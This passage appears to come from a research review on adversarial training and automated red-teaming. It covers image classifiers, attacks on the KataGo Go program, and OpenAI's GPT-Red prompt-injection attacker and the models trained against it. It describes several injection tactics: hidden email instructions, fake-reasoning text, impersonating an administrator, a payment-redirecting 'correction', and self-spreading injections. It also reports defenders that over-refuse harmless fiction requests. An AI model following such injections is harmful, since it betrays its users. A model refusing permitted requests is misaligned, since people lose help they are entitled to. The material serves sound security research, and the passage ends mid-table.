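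Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved a similar result for a simple statistical task with one strong clue and many weak ones. On this task, no classifier does better than guessing when its accuracy is averaged over the two kinds of attack. They caution that real images are far more complicated, so the proof doesn't settle whether real classifiers face the same conflict.

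### Kinds of change absent from training

Tramèr and Boneh therefore trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against small changes to every pixel, against changes limited only in their total size across all pixels, and against slight rotations and shifts. The table gives the percentage of test images each classifier got right when the attacker could choose, for each image, the more damaging of two kinds of change.

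| Training | Every pixel, or limited total | Every pixel, or rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Changes to every pixel | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| The other kind in the column | 53.1 | 0.0 |
| Both kinds | 61.1 | 65.7 |

The classifier trained on changes to every pixel scored 71.0 percent when the attacker could use only those changes, so most of its resistance disappeared when the attacker could choose another kind of attack. Transfer between kinds of attack also depended on the direction. Training against changes whose total size was limited gave substantial protection against small changes to every pixel, while training on rotations gave none.

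Training on both kinds of attack worked much better than training on either alone, although accuracy against each kind was usually 5 to 10 percentage points lower than that of a model trained only on that kind. The protection did not fully extend to combinations. When the attacker mixed a smaller rotation with smaller pixel changes, accuracy fell from 65.7 to 56.0 percent. A chatbot trained separately on role-playing prompts and on requests in code could have a similar gap for prompts that combine them.

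### Overfitting to the attack

A network can also do well against the attack used in training yet fail against other changes, even ones within the allowed limits. The best-known case involves training with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one large step instead of PGD's many small ones and so needs less compute. *Fast is better than free* (2020) introduced the term "catastrophic overfitting" for runs in which accuracy against PGD suddenly fell to zero, even on the training images.

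*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes an example in which a network trained against the FGSM attack lost its resistance to other attacks around the 13th pass through the training data. Its accuracy against FGSM jumped at the same time, so a developer who tested only against FGSM would have seen a large improvement.

FGSM calculates the slope of the loss at the original image and follows it to the limit. That works if the slope stays roughly the same along the way. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes how a network can learn to make the slope misleading, so that the large step ends somewhere harmless while damaging changes remain nearby. According to *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), this can happen even in a network with a single layer of a few filters. The paper's remedy, GradAlign, adds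 a penalty when the slope differs between points within the limit.

Tramèr and Boneh found that stronger attacks don't always prevent this. Their digit classifiers learned to ignore any pixel below a certain brightness, which stopped small changes to every pixel. It also removed the gradients that attacks use to search for other kinds of change. Attacks that don't use gradients still worked, and a classifier trained on three kinds of change was only 52 percent accurate against them. A classifier that masked its gradients in this way had a lower training loss on two of these kinds of attack than classifiers trained specifically to resist them. Training can therefore favour evasion over resistance, even if the network cannot detect that it is being tested.

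Robust overfitting is slower, and in it the network overfits to the training images. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) found that after some point, further adversarial training keeps lowering the loss on attacked training images but raises it on attacked test images. In one case, stopping early cut the error rate under attack from 31.1 to 28.4 percent. More data largely removes the problem. When *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) added 20 million generated images, the network performed best at the end of training, and stopping early brought little benefit.

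### Image benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, scores classifiers with AutoAttack. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard, whose listed accuracy under attack ranged from 43.21 to 70.69 percent. The network from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* had the highest listed accuracy. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8 percent with the same limit on pixel changes but a weaker test, so accuracy has since risen by roughly 25 points or more.

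Progress on the leaderboard seems to have slowed. *VanillaBench* (2026) took from it 98 CIFAR-10 models for this limit, all published between 2018 and 2024. The lack of newer entries doesn't prove that the method can't improve further, because researchers may have moved on to language models.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined whether a lack of scale explained the remaining failures. Its projected accuracy on attacked images levelled off near 90 percent. People in a small study also got about 90 percent of the attacked images right, because about a tenth of the images no longer fit their original labels. A perfect score is therefore the wrong target, but a classifier at 71 percent still fails on many images that people recognise. The paper concluded that closing the gap would take more efficient training and better network designs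 rather than scale alone.

All these figures measure resistance to one kind of change with a limit known in advance, so a high score is little evidence of resistance to other kinds.

### An attack on superhuman Go programs

In Go, players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. It might seem unlikely to have simple weaknesses, because it trained entirely against an opponent of equal strength.

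Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo. An attacker could run KataGo's network to predict its replies but had no access to its weights. The first successful attacker got KataGo to pass while behind on points, which ended the game. It was trained with 0.13 percent as much computing power as KataGo and won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search.

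The researchers then prohibited KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and trained a new attacker. This attacker exploited a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, and then surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't respond to the threat until it was too late to save the ring. This "cyclic" attack won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and training the attacker took less than 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. The attack still won 72 percent of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move.

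The attacker was a poor Go player that lost to amateurs, but it beat KataGo, which beats professionals. Its one trick also worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began training the program on cyclic positions in December 2022. The share of its practice games that started from such positions was 0.08 percent at first and later a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, according to the project website *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo beat the original attacker in 94.1 percent of 2,000 games even without search. But after further training against the updated KataGo network, the attacker won 47 percent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

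In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a cyclic attacker that won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 network at the same setting. Wu added positions from that attacker to KataGo's training, and by May 2024 the attacker's win rate had dropped to 3 percent. Another new cyclic attacker then won 75 percent. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones and can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* had compared such retraining to squeezing a balloon, in that it only moves the weak spot.

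### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

The developer of KataGo also had to preserve the program's playing strength, so cyclic positions made up only a small fraction of its training. Tseng and colleagues ran a more concentrated version with nine rounds. They started with the original cyclic attacker and the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues had beaten. In each round, the defender played 18 percent of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the updated defender.

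Each defender quickly learned to win more than 95 percent of games against the attacker it trained on, when it examined 256 positions per move. The final defender also beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, which shows clear historical progress without forgetting. Its training data still included games from every round, as in a hall of fame, although the researchers had not planned this.

To test global progress, the researchers trained three attackers against the final defender. One continued from the eighth round's attacker. The other two had no access to the intermediate defenders; one started from the original cyclic attacker and the other from an early version that had not yet discovered the cyclic attack. The table shows each attacker's compute, including the compute used for its earlier versions, as a share of the compute used for the defender.

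| Attacker's starting point | Compute | Win rate against the final defender |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker from the eighth round | 26% | 59% at 4,096 positions per move, 42% at 65,536 |
| Original cyclic attacker | 9% | 91% at 512 positions per move, 5% at 4,096 |
| Early version without the cyclic attack | 5% | 81% at 512 positions per move, 4% at 4,096 |

KataGo is already superhuman at 64 positions per move, so all three attackers beat a very strong player. The nine rounds gave some protection. The two attackers from outside the loop mostly failed against deeper search, whereas the original attacker had won 97 percent of games against the original network at 4,096 positions. But the attacker from the eighth round found an attack that worked even at 65,536 positions, so the weakness remained.

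The defence also made the network a weaker Go player in general. The original KataGo network won 66 percent of games against the final defender at 4,096 positions per move.

The round-by-round results could also make the defenders look more resistant than they were. The new attackers did poorly in the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds, but the last attacker beat the defenders from those rounds too. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had probably got stuck refining a mediocre attack. The original attacker had made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor) before it suddenly improved, so even a long run without success is weak evidence of resistance.

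### What the defended program had learned

Every attacker in the nine rounds used a cyclic attack. The attacks differed in the ring's size and position, and especially in the group inside it, which some attackers made large and others nearly as small as possible. Some also added local fights over single stones. Tseng and colleagues judged that a person who could beat one of these attacks would almost certainly beat them all, usually by capturing the inside group before the ring was in danger. The defender had learned to handle the variants it had met and some similar ones, but had not learned a general rule for beating cyclic attacks.

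In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a post about the same research, KataGo's developer explained why the variants are so hard to cover. Rings differ in size, in how firmly their stones connect, in how many empty points remain around each group, and in many other ways, and these differences combine into a very large number of variants. Self-play rarely produces rings, so KataGo gets little training on them, and what it learns from ordinary fights doesn't transfer well enough. An attacker that finds one working variant has little reason to look for others, so one round of training may fix KataGo's weakness to only that variant.

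Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board through small local patches. They trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. It played at roughly the level of top humans, but a cyclic attacker trained against it won 78 percent of games. The more likely cause is self-play, in which both sides make the same misjudgement, so neither exploits it.

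KataGo learned to stop the later cyclic attacker faster than the original one, whose win rate fell sharply only after several hundred million training steps. This is one hint that the defence became more general, since earlier practice with rings may have made new variants easier to learn. But the share of training positions with rings had also grown, which could explain the faster learning without any broader skill.

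The evidence on attack skill is also weak. The last attacker beat all the earlier defenders, and its method worked against much deeper search than the methods of the two attackers from outside the loop. But it had also used far more compute, and the attacker that won 75 percent against the May 2024 KataGo also worked against deep search without going through the nine rounds. Attackers didn't clearly get faster at finding weaknesses either. The third round's attacker took 273 GPU-days and the ninth's took 1,005, although these times aren't strictly comparable because the researchers stopped the runs at different points.

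More recent, anecdotal news suggests that the problem persists. In August 2026, former world champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people could now beat the best programs by playing messy, deliberately foolish-looking moves, according to 凤凰网科技's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). Ke said this could work even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. In conventional play, by contrast, even the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, had a two-stone head start when he faced KataGo in a July match. The head start was worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin lost the first game badly and won the next two, according to 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026).

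### Scale, variety and prior knowledge

Someone who expects red teaming to produce general resistance could reply that these systems lacked something that modern language models have, or could have.

Scale is the most obvious possible source of resistance to attack, and it does matter in image recognition. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD learned nothing useful and gave every image the same label, while larger ones learned to resist. In Go, however, weak players beat a program whose ordinary skill was already far above human level, so general ability did not make it resistant. Giving the program more time per move helped only gradually against the strongest attacks.

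The reply is more convincing if scale means the amount of adversarial training. Training the defender over the nine rounds took 282 GPU-days, about 1.3 percent of the compute used to train the network it started from. Finding the attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times as much. The researchers stopped because they ran out of compute, so the effect of many more rounds is unknown.

More rounds of the same kind might not have helped enough, because each attacker grew out of the previous one and all of them used rings. Tseng and colleagues identify two main gaps: the attacks lack diversity, and the defences generalise inefficiently. They suggest finding more efficient ways to produce many different attacks, or training with a population of opponents. The image results partly support this, since adding a second kind of change to training helped a lot. But the designers had thought of both kinds,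 and accuracy fell again when an attacker combined them.

Prior knowledge is the hardest part of the reply to dismiss. A Go player who sees a ring of stones for the first time already understands that any surrounded group can die, whatever its shape. The image classifiers learned only from labelled pictures, and KataGo only from its own games. A language model has been trained on text about fraud, manipulation and security failures, so it may already have a concept that covers an unfamiliar attack, and training might only need to connect that concept to its behaviour. Experiments on Go and images can't test this, nor can they support Tseng and colleagues' opposite argument that resistance will be even harder to achieve in more open-ended settings than Go. Go is easier in some ways, since the attacker has few legal moves and good play never conflicts with safe play, but a Go program has no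 knowledge of anything except Go.

The gift attack shows that giving a network relevant information doesn't ensure that the network will use it. KataGo's input includes the rule against repeated positions and marks every move the rule forbids. Yet its developer found that the network's predictions in positions from the gift attack didn't change with the version of the rule in force. The same shape appears fairly often in normal games, where the rule almost never affects the result, so the network had apparently learned to treat the shape as harmless.

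## GPT-Red and the models trained against it

Language models can draw on knowledge that KataGo lacked, and OpenAI has put substantial resources into training its models to attack and to resist attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published test so far of whether repeated rounds build broad skill. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, a language model, to attack other models, using about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for one of its recent GPT-5 models.

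### Prompt injection

GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, which means getting a model to follow instructions from someone who has no authority to give them. In a direct injection, the user tries to override the developer's rules. For example, a customer might persuade a shop's chatbot to reveal a discount code that the shop told it to keep secret. In an indirect injection, an outsider hides instructions in something an agent reads while it works, such as an email, a web page or a file. If a user asks an assistant to summarise their emails, one email might contain an instruction to forward the rest to a stranger.

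OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source: its own rules first, then the developer's, then the user's, and text from tools last. A defender that always knew the source of each piece of text and applied this ranking would resist any injection, however it was worded, so the defender has a general rule to learn. There is no such simple rule for jailbreaks, which try to get harmful help that a model normally refuses. Users are entitled to make requests, so the model has to judge each one by its content.

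### The training loop

Suppose the defender's task is to read a user's email and put the meetings on a calendar. One pass through the loop then goes as follows:

1. The program selects this task and one of several defenders. It decides where the attack may go, here the body of one email, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to send a private file to an outside address.
2. The attacker sees the user's latest message and the original email. It writes a draft, tries it on the defender, looks at what the defender does, and revises. After a limited number of tries it submits one final attack.
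3. Simple programs and language models check that the attack is valid. An attack earns nothing if it changes something that a real outsider could not control.
4. The program puts the final attack into the email, and the defender continues its work from there.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieved its goal. The defender earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing the calendar, so it can't do well by refusing to work.
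6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Practice attempts against the defender help even an untrained attacker. Wallace and colleagues gave such an attacker a fixed number of queries to the defender. The attacker succeeded more often when it used the queries to refine an attack than when it used them for independent attempts.

OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it against a varied group of defenders, much as AlphaStar's league trained its players against varied opponents. In a slower loop across OpenAI's products, weaker forerunners of GPT-Red supplied attacks for training each production model since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or since GPT-5.3, according to OpenAI's accompanying post, *GPT‑Red* (2026). GPT-Red then supplied attacks for training GPT-5.6 after its own training had ended.

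### Many defenders and many styles of attack

Wallace and colleagues ran smaller experiments with direct injections to study how the attacker and defender develop. The attacker's success rate rose and fell repeatedly as it found new strategies and the defender learned to stop them. The same curve could appear if the two sides were only cycling through old strategies, so the researchers also tested saved attackers against saved defenders from different points in the run. Later attackers did better against nearly all the defenders, as in an arms race. The attacker began with plain commands to ignore earlier instructions. It started using fake reasoning, in which the injected text imitates the defender's own train of thought, only later in training.

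Wallace and colleagues also tried training only the attacker. It learned mainly to beat the defender it trained on, did worse against held-out defenders, and was more likely to settle on one style of attack. This result is the paper's most direct evidence that attackers gain breadth when defenders learn too, but the researchers give no figures for it.

In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks even though both sides were training, as Perez and colleagues' attacker had settled on questions about invisibility. Adding defenders with different strengths made relying on a single style of attack less rewarding. In one early run, the researchers trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tested whether the attacks that beat each one also worked on the other eight. Many did not work well, which suggests that the attacker had learned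 to probe each defender for its particular weaknesses.

None of those nine defenders was learning, so a variety of opponents can apparently produce fitted attacks even when the opponents don't adapt. In the full GPT-Red run, the defenders were both varied and learning, and the paper doesn't separate the effects of the two.

### The attacker on unfamiliar tasks

The largest comparison with people used scenarios from a competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition. According to Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent both performed the harmful action and hid it from the user.

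OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in them. The scenarios' goals and settings differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for the human red teamers. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

In a separate test, GPT-Red tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten held-out scenarios. The set-up was unfamiliar to GPT-Red and let it choose which scenario to attack next and apply lessons from one to another. The researchers ran the test three times each with GPT-Red and GPT-5.5, the model GPT-Red had started from. Both made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

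GPT-Red also attacked a working vending machine business in OpenAI's office. An AI agent made by Andon Labs ran it, setting prices, ordering stock and answering customers' messages. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulation. It then impersonated an administrator to get the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. It also got the agent to order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. Because this was a single system, the result doesn't give a success rate, but it shows that the skill can work outside a test environment.

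Part of this skill predates the training. In the competition scenarios, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human red teamers when it wrote a single attack without access to the defender, and it improved substantially when it could test drafts. Some of the gap between 13 and 84 percent therefore comes from general ability and from practice on the target. The training still helped, since GPT-Red beat GPT-5.5 with the same access. The ten data-theft scenarios suggest that the training helped most on hard tasks.

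These results are evidence of a broad attack skill within prompt injection, across new goals, tools and settings. They are weaker evidence of skill against unfamiliar kinds of defender, because Wallace and colleagues name only OpenAI models as defenders.

### What GPT-5.6 learned to resist

Before training GPT-5.6, OpenAI set aside three kinds of indirect injection:

- Stronger attacks: it ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half.
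- New tasks: in each area of use, such as web search, it kept one whole dataset out of training.
- A new area: it kept out all attacks on agents that write and run code.

As training went on, the share of these attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted rose above 50 percent on every set and reached 89 percent on the best. The paper's best evidence for broad resistance comes from code, an area GPT-5.6 wasn't trained on, because the model had to apply what it learned from emails and web pages. The tests were hard because OpenAI had picked attacks that worked on other models. Even so, nearly half of the attacks may have succeeded on the set where GPT-5.6 did worst.

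The researchers also ran GPT-Red in the competition scenarios against each production model from GPT-5.3 onward. Its average success rate per attempt fell with every release, to below 4 percent for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in the human-written dataset for the 2025 competition. An automatic grader counted one of these attacks as a success, but human inspection showed that the grader was wrong.

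Results on direct injections were even stronger. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 percent of fake-reasoning attacks, compared with 5.2 percent for GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 failed one-sixth as often on its hardest set of direct injections as the company's best model had four months earlier. The company also found no loss of ordinary ability and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests, whereas the hardened version of KataGo became weaker at Go.

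The fake-reasoning result is the most striking of these, but it is one of the less informative about general skill because GPT-5.6 had probably been trained on many similar attacks. An early version of GPT-Red discovered the attack, and OpenAI trained later models on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.1 came before any training against strong automated attackers, and the two models also differ in other ways.

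Most of the other tests have a similar weakness. OpenAI compared the two models on six sets of direct injections. GPT-Red or related attackers wrote five of them, and players of an online game called Tensor Trust wrote the sixth. The paper's comparison of training methods uses the same six sets. Defenders trained against a learning attacker improved faster and ended up more resistant than those trained against a fixed one, even when the fixed attacker could refine its attacks on the defender. But the defenders trained against a learning attacker had an advantage, because they had practised against the kind of attacker that wrote most of the test.

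The competition exercise was harder to pass from memory because GPT-Red could adapt each attack to GPT-5.6. However, GPT-Red had finished training before it attacked GPT-5.6. Nasr and colleagues showed in 2025 that stronger adaptive attacks could get past defences, and the final defender in the Go experiment lost to newly trained attackers. Wallace and colleagues report no test in which a new attacker was trained against a frozen GPT-5.6.

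### How the resistance held up outside OpenAI

In the first outside results, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, was only slightly better than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI's own tests had appeared to show a large improvement. Anthropic tested its own and other companies' models on a set of indirect injections in July 2026. It had developed the test with Gray Swan and with government AI institutes in Britain and the United States, and it covered 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to TechFeed. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 20.0 percent chance of beating GPT-5.6 Sol and a 20.8 percent chance of beating GPT-5.5, according to the results quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

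This may be partly because GPT-5.5 had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. But there was plenty of room to improve, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed only 2.0 percent of the time under the same conditions.

The other two GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, make the mismatch clearer. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for all three models on indirect injections. The table compares these figures with the outside test's results, in percent.

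| | OpenAI's test, average success per attempt | Outside test, at least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 3.77 | 20.0 |
| Terra | 3.32 | 30.4 |
| Luna | 2.94 | 43.9 |

The models rank in opposite orders on the two tests. The differences in OpenAI's test may be too small to mean much, but in the outside test Luna failed more than twice as often as Sol. A model's resistance to GPT-Red was therefore a poor predictor of its resistance to other attackers. One possible explanation is that all three models learned to recognise GPT-Red's attacks about equally well, while resisting unfamiliar attacks depended on their general judgement, which is better in the more capable model.

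Single attempts against Sol succeeded 3.1 percent of the time in the outside test, close to the rate in OpenAI's test. If every attempt in every scenario had the same independent chance, 15 attempts would succeed at least once about 38 percent of the time. The actual figure was 20 percent, so Sol's failures were concentrated in certain scenarios. An attacker who finds one of those scenarios succeeds far more often than the average attempt.

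OpenAI used the same approach on its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, and this time an outside test also showed a gain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a Gray Swan test with 1,810 attacks from competitions held in 2026. With 15 attempts per scenario, the success rate was 8.5 percent against Astra and 27.0 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 had resisted all the attacks from the 2025 competition, but it did not resist all the newer ones, which may also have been harder.

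Astra resisted 99.79 percent of OpenAI's own indirect injections, up from 96.23 percent for Sol. Failures fell about 18-fold, compared with about threefold in the Gray Swan test. The two tests count attempts differently, so the ratios aren't strictly comparable. But the larger gain against the familiar attacker is consistent with some of the resistance being specific to GPT-Red.

It is uncertain how much of the gain in outside testing comes from GPT-Red, because Astra is also a more capable model and received other new safety training, and Gray Swan tested a version with safeguards enabled. Gray Swan also used a fixed set of attacks, so the result doesn't show how well Astra would resist people who had time to study it.

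The gain also varied within the GPT-6 family. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 percent of direct injections and 97.13 percent of indirect ones in OpenAI's October tests. If Sol and Astra took the same indirect test, nearly 14 times as many attacks succeeded against Sol as against Astra. Agents that read email and web pages are most exposed to indirect injection.

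### Jailbreaks and attacks that came later

GPT-Red had less practice with jailbreaks, attacks hidden in images, and attacks that build up over several messages. Success with ordinary prompt injections therefore doesn't show success with these attacks.

OpenAI tested Astra on jailbreaks with a fixed collection of prompts and with attackers that adapt to the model's replies over several turns. Half of the fixed prompts came from an attacker whose output was never used in training. Against the adaptive attackers, the model passed only if it gave no harmful help in any of a set number of attempts. OpenAI describes these attackers as quite different from those in training and regards Astra's improvement as promising evidence of generalisation. It is better evidence than most of the GPT-5.6 results, because the attackers could adapt and were new to the model. However, OpenAI built both the attackers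 and the model, and the fixed prompts came from attackers told to beat earlier models, which makes those models look worse compared with Astra.

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had also discovered a new kind of prompt injection, which spreads like a computer worm (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). An agent that read one copied it into its own emails and files, where other agents could pick it up. OpenAI saw this only in simulation and plans to train future models against it. The discovery suggests that GPT-Red is a skilled attacker, but it also means that the defenders' earlier training had not covered this behaviour. OpenAI had expected such gaps, writing in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025).

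A later model can also lose a protection that an earlier one had. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes outside tests using requests for help evading biological screening. The testers switched off the model's usual external filters to see what it would refuse by itself. Earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused such requests, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely did. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every one. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so anyone who tested only those would have missed the loss.

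## Smaller language-model experiments on what makes skill broad or narrow

The GPT-Red run didn't separate the effect of varied defenders from the effect of defenders that learn. Other groups have run similar training loops on much smaller models, mostly with 3 to 14 billion parameters. At that size, researchers can repeat the training with the attacker or defender frozen, or with one part of the setup changed.

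### Freezing one side of the loop

In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B to resist indirect prompt injections. The attacker is a larger language model with fixed weights. It records which attacks have worked on each task, builds new ones from them, and favours attacks that do their harm several steps after the agent reads them.

One attack from this search starts with a landlord's letter asking a tenant to raise a standing order to €1,350. The attacker added a "correction" about the date of the increase. This correction told the tenant's assistant to update the standing order and then send €50 of arrears to another account, both of which look like routine banking.

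Yang and colleagues ran the loop three ways. An attack counted as a success if the agent carried out the attacker's goal.

| Run | Attack success in the first round | In the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and defender both change | 29.4% | 3.2% |
| Attacks stay fixed | 40.4% | 0.0% |
| Defender stays fixed | 27.3% | 66.2% |

With fixed attacks, the attack success rate fell to 4.5 percent within three rounds, so the defender had little left to learn from later rounds. Each run measured success on its own attacks, so the rates can't be compared across runs, and this run's having the best numbers in the log doesn't show that it produced the best defender.

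The order reversed when the researchers tested both defenders on the same held-out tasks from AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection. Attacks succeeded 36.4 percent of the time against the original model, 9.7 percent against the defender trained on fixed attacks, and 4.2 percent against the one trained with a live attacker. The fixed attacks also came from AgentDojo, which should have favoured the defender trained on them. That defender had learned to stop every attack in its training set but still failed on about a tenth of similar attacks in new tasks.

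A separate experiment suggests why fixed attacks teach so little. Yang and colleagues rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks by hand so that the harmful step came later and seemed part of the task. They kept the attacker's goal, the injection point and the misused tool the same. Three published defences, Meta-SecAlign, TSGuard and PIGuard, let through 3, 4 and 7 of the original attacks and 10, 26 and 16 of the rewritten ones. Much of their apparent resistance had depended on how abruptly the original attacks departed from the task.

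The same pattern appears with jailbreaks. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had one model play both attacker and defender, a method they call Self-RedTeam. As attacker, the model rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and it wins if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request. The researchers compared this co-training with training the defender alone on fixed attacks. They also trained both versions on ordinary conversations to keep them helpful. For four public sets of adversarial prompts, the table gives the share of harmful prompts that a 14-billion-parameter model answered harmfully.

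| Test set | Before training | Trained on fixed attacks | Co-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |

Co-training did clearly better on three of the four sets. As in CoDeL, the defender trained on fixed attacks quickly became nearly perfect against its training prompts, but that success carried over poorly.

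Neither comparison shows whether the benefit comes from seeing more varied attacks or from attacks aimed at the defender's current weaknesses, because the live attacker supplied new attacks throughout training while the fixed set repeated. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, co-training also used about 50 percent more training samples. Pagie and Mitchell separated the effect of variety from that of targeting in their experiments with evolving test strings by including a version that drew new random tests every generation. A language-model equivalent would use an attacker that keeps writing new prompts but never learns which ones worked.

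Liu and colleagues also prove that no prompt draws an unsafe answer if their game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. The proof assumes that a refusal scores zero and an unsafe answer scores below zero. If some prompt drew an unsafe answer, the attacker could send only that prompt and push the average score below zero. The defender would then do better by refusing everything, so the game could not have been at equilibrium. The result covers only safety as the judge scores it, and it doesn't show that training reaches the equilibrium. The co-trained model above still failed on 37 percent of the WildJailbreak prompts.

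### Where the attacks come from

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) held the training procedure constant and changed only the source of the attacks. One version of the defender, based on Llama 3.1 8B, trained on attacks from PAIR, a published method that rewrites a request after each refusal. The other trained on attacks from an attacker that had learned by reinforcement learning, without seeing any example of a jailbreak.

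They scored answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which gives refusals zero and scores other answers by how specific and convincing they are, so that a vague or useless answer doesn't count as a full success. The scores in the table are averages over two sets of harmful requests. TAP searches through branching rewrites of a prompt, AutoDAN mutates prompts, and PAP uses persuasion techniques.

| Attack method in the test | Before training | Trained on PAIR attacks | Trained on the learned attacker's prompts |
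|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| TAP, AutoDAN and PAP | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Translation into rarer languages | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Training on PAIR protected the defender well against PAIR but very little against the other three English-language methods. Training on the learned attacker's prompts protected less well against PAIR but halved the average score of the other three methods. Neither defender had been trained on translated requests, and both became slightly worse at handling them.

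Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that their attacker had discovered basic ways of framing a request that many jailbreaks share. The defender's mistakes support this, but also show that its skill was cruder than the scores suggest. The attacker had settled largely on fiction and role play. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the defender answered 96 percent of questions about public figures' privacy but only 8 percent of those set in safe contexts such as games and stories. It answered 44.4 percent of the harmless prompts overall, compared with the 92.4 percent that Liu and colleagues measured for the same model before any such training.

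A defender can therefore resist several unfamiliar attack methods by refusing any request with a feature they share. This defence is broader than memorising one method, but it would not stop an attack without that feature, and it also leads the defender to refuse people who want help with a crime novel. The defender's score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation and reasoning, also fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. It refused none of 100 harmless everyday instructions, but those came from the same collection as its harmless training examples.

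Resistance to prompt injection seems to conflict less with usefulness than resistance to jailbreaks does. Yang and colleagues gave their defender separate rewards for ignoring the attack and for making progress on the user's task. When they removed the reward for progress, the defender completed 57.4 percent of ordinary tasks instead of 77.9 percent, and the attack success rate rose from 4.2 to 11.9 percent. Resisting an injection mostly requires an agent to keep working on the user's task. A chatbot can't resist a jailbreak this way, because the user's request is itself the attack.

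### Diminishing returns over rounds

Markasserithodi and colleagues repeated their cycle twice more, each time training the attacker against the latest defender and training the defender on the attacks that worked. As in MART, each round helped less than the one before.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
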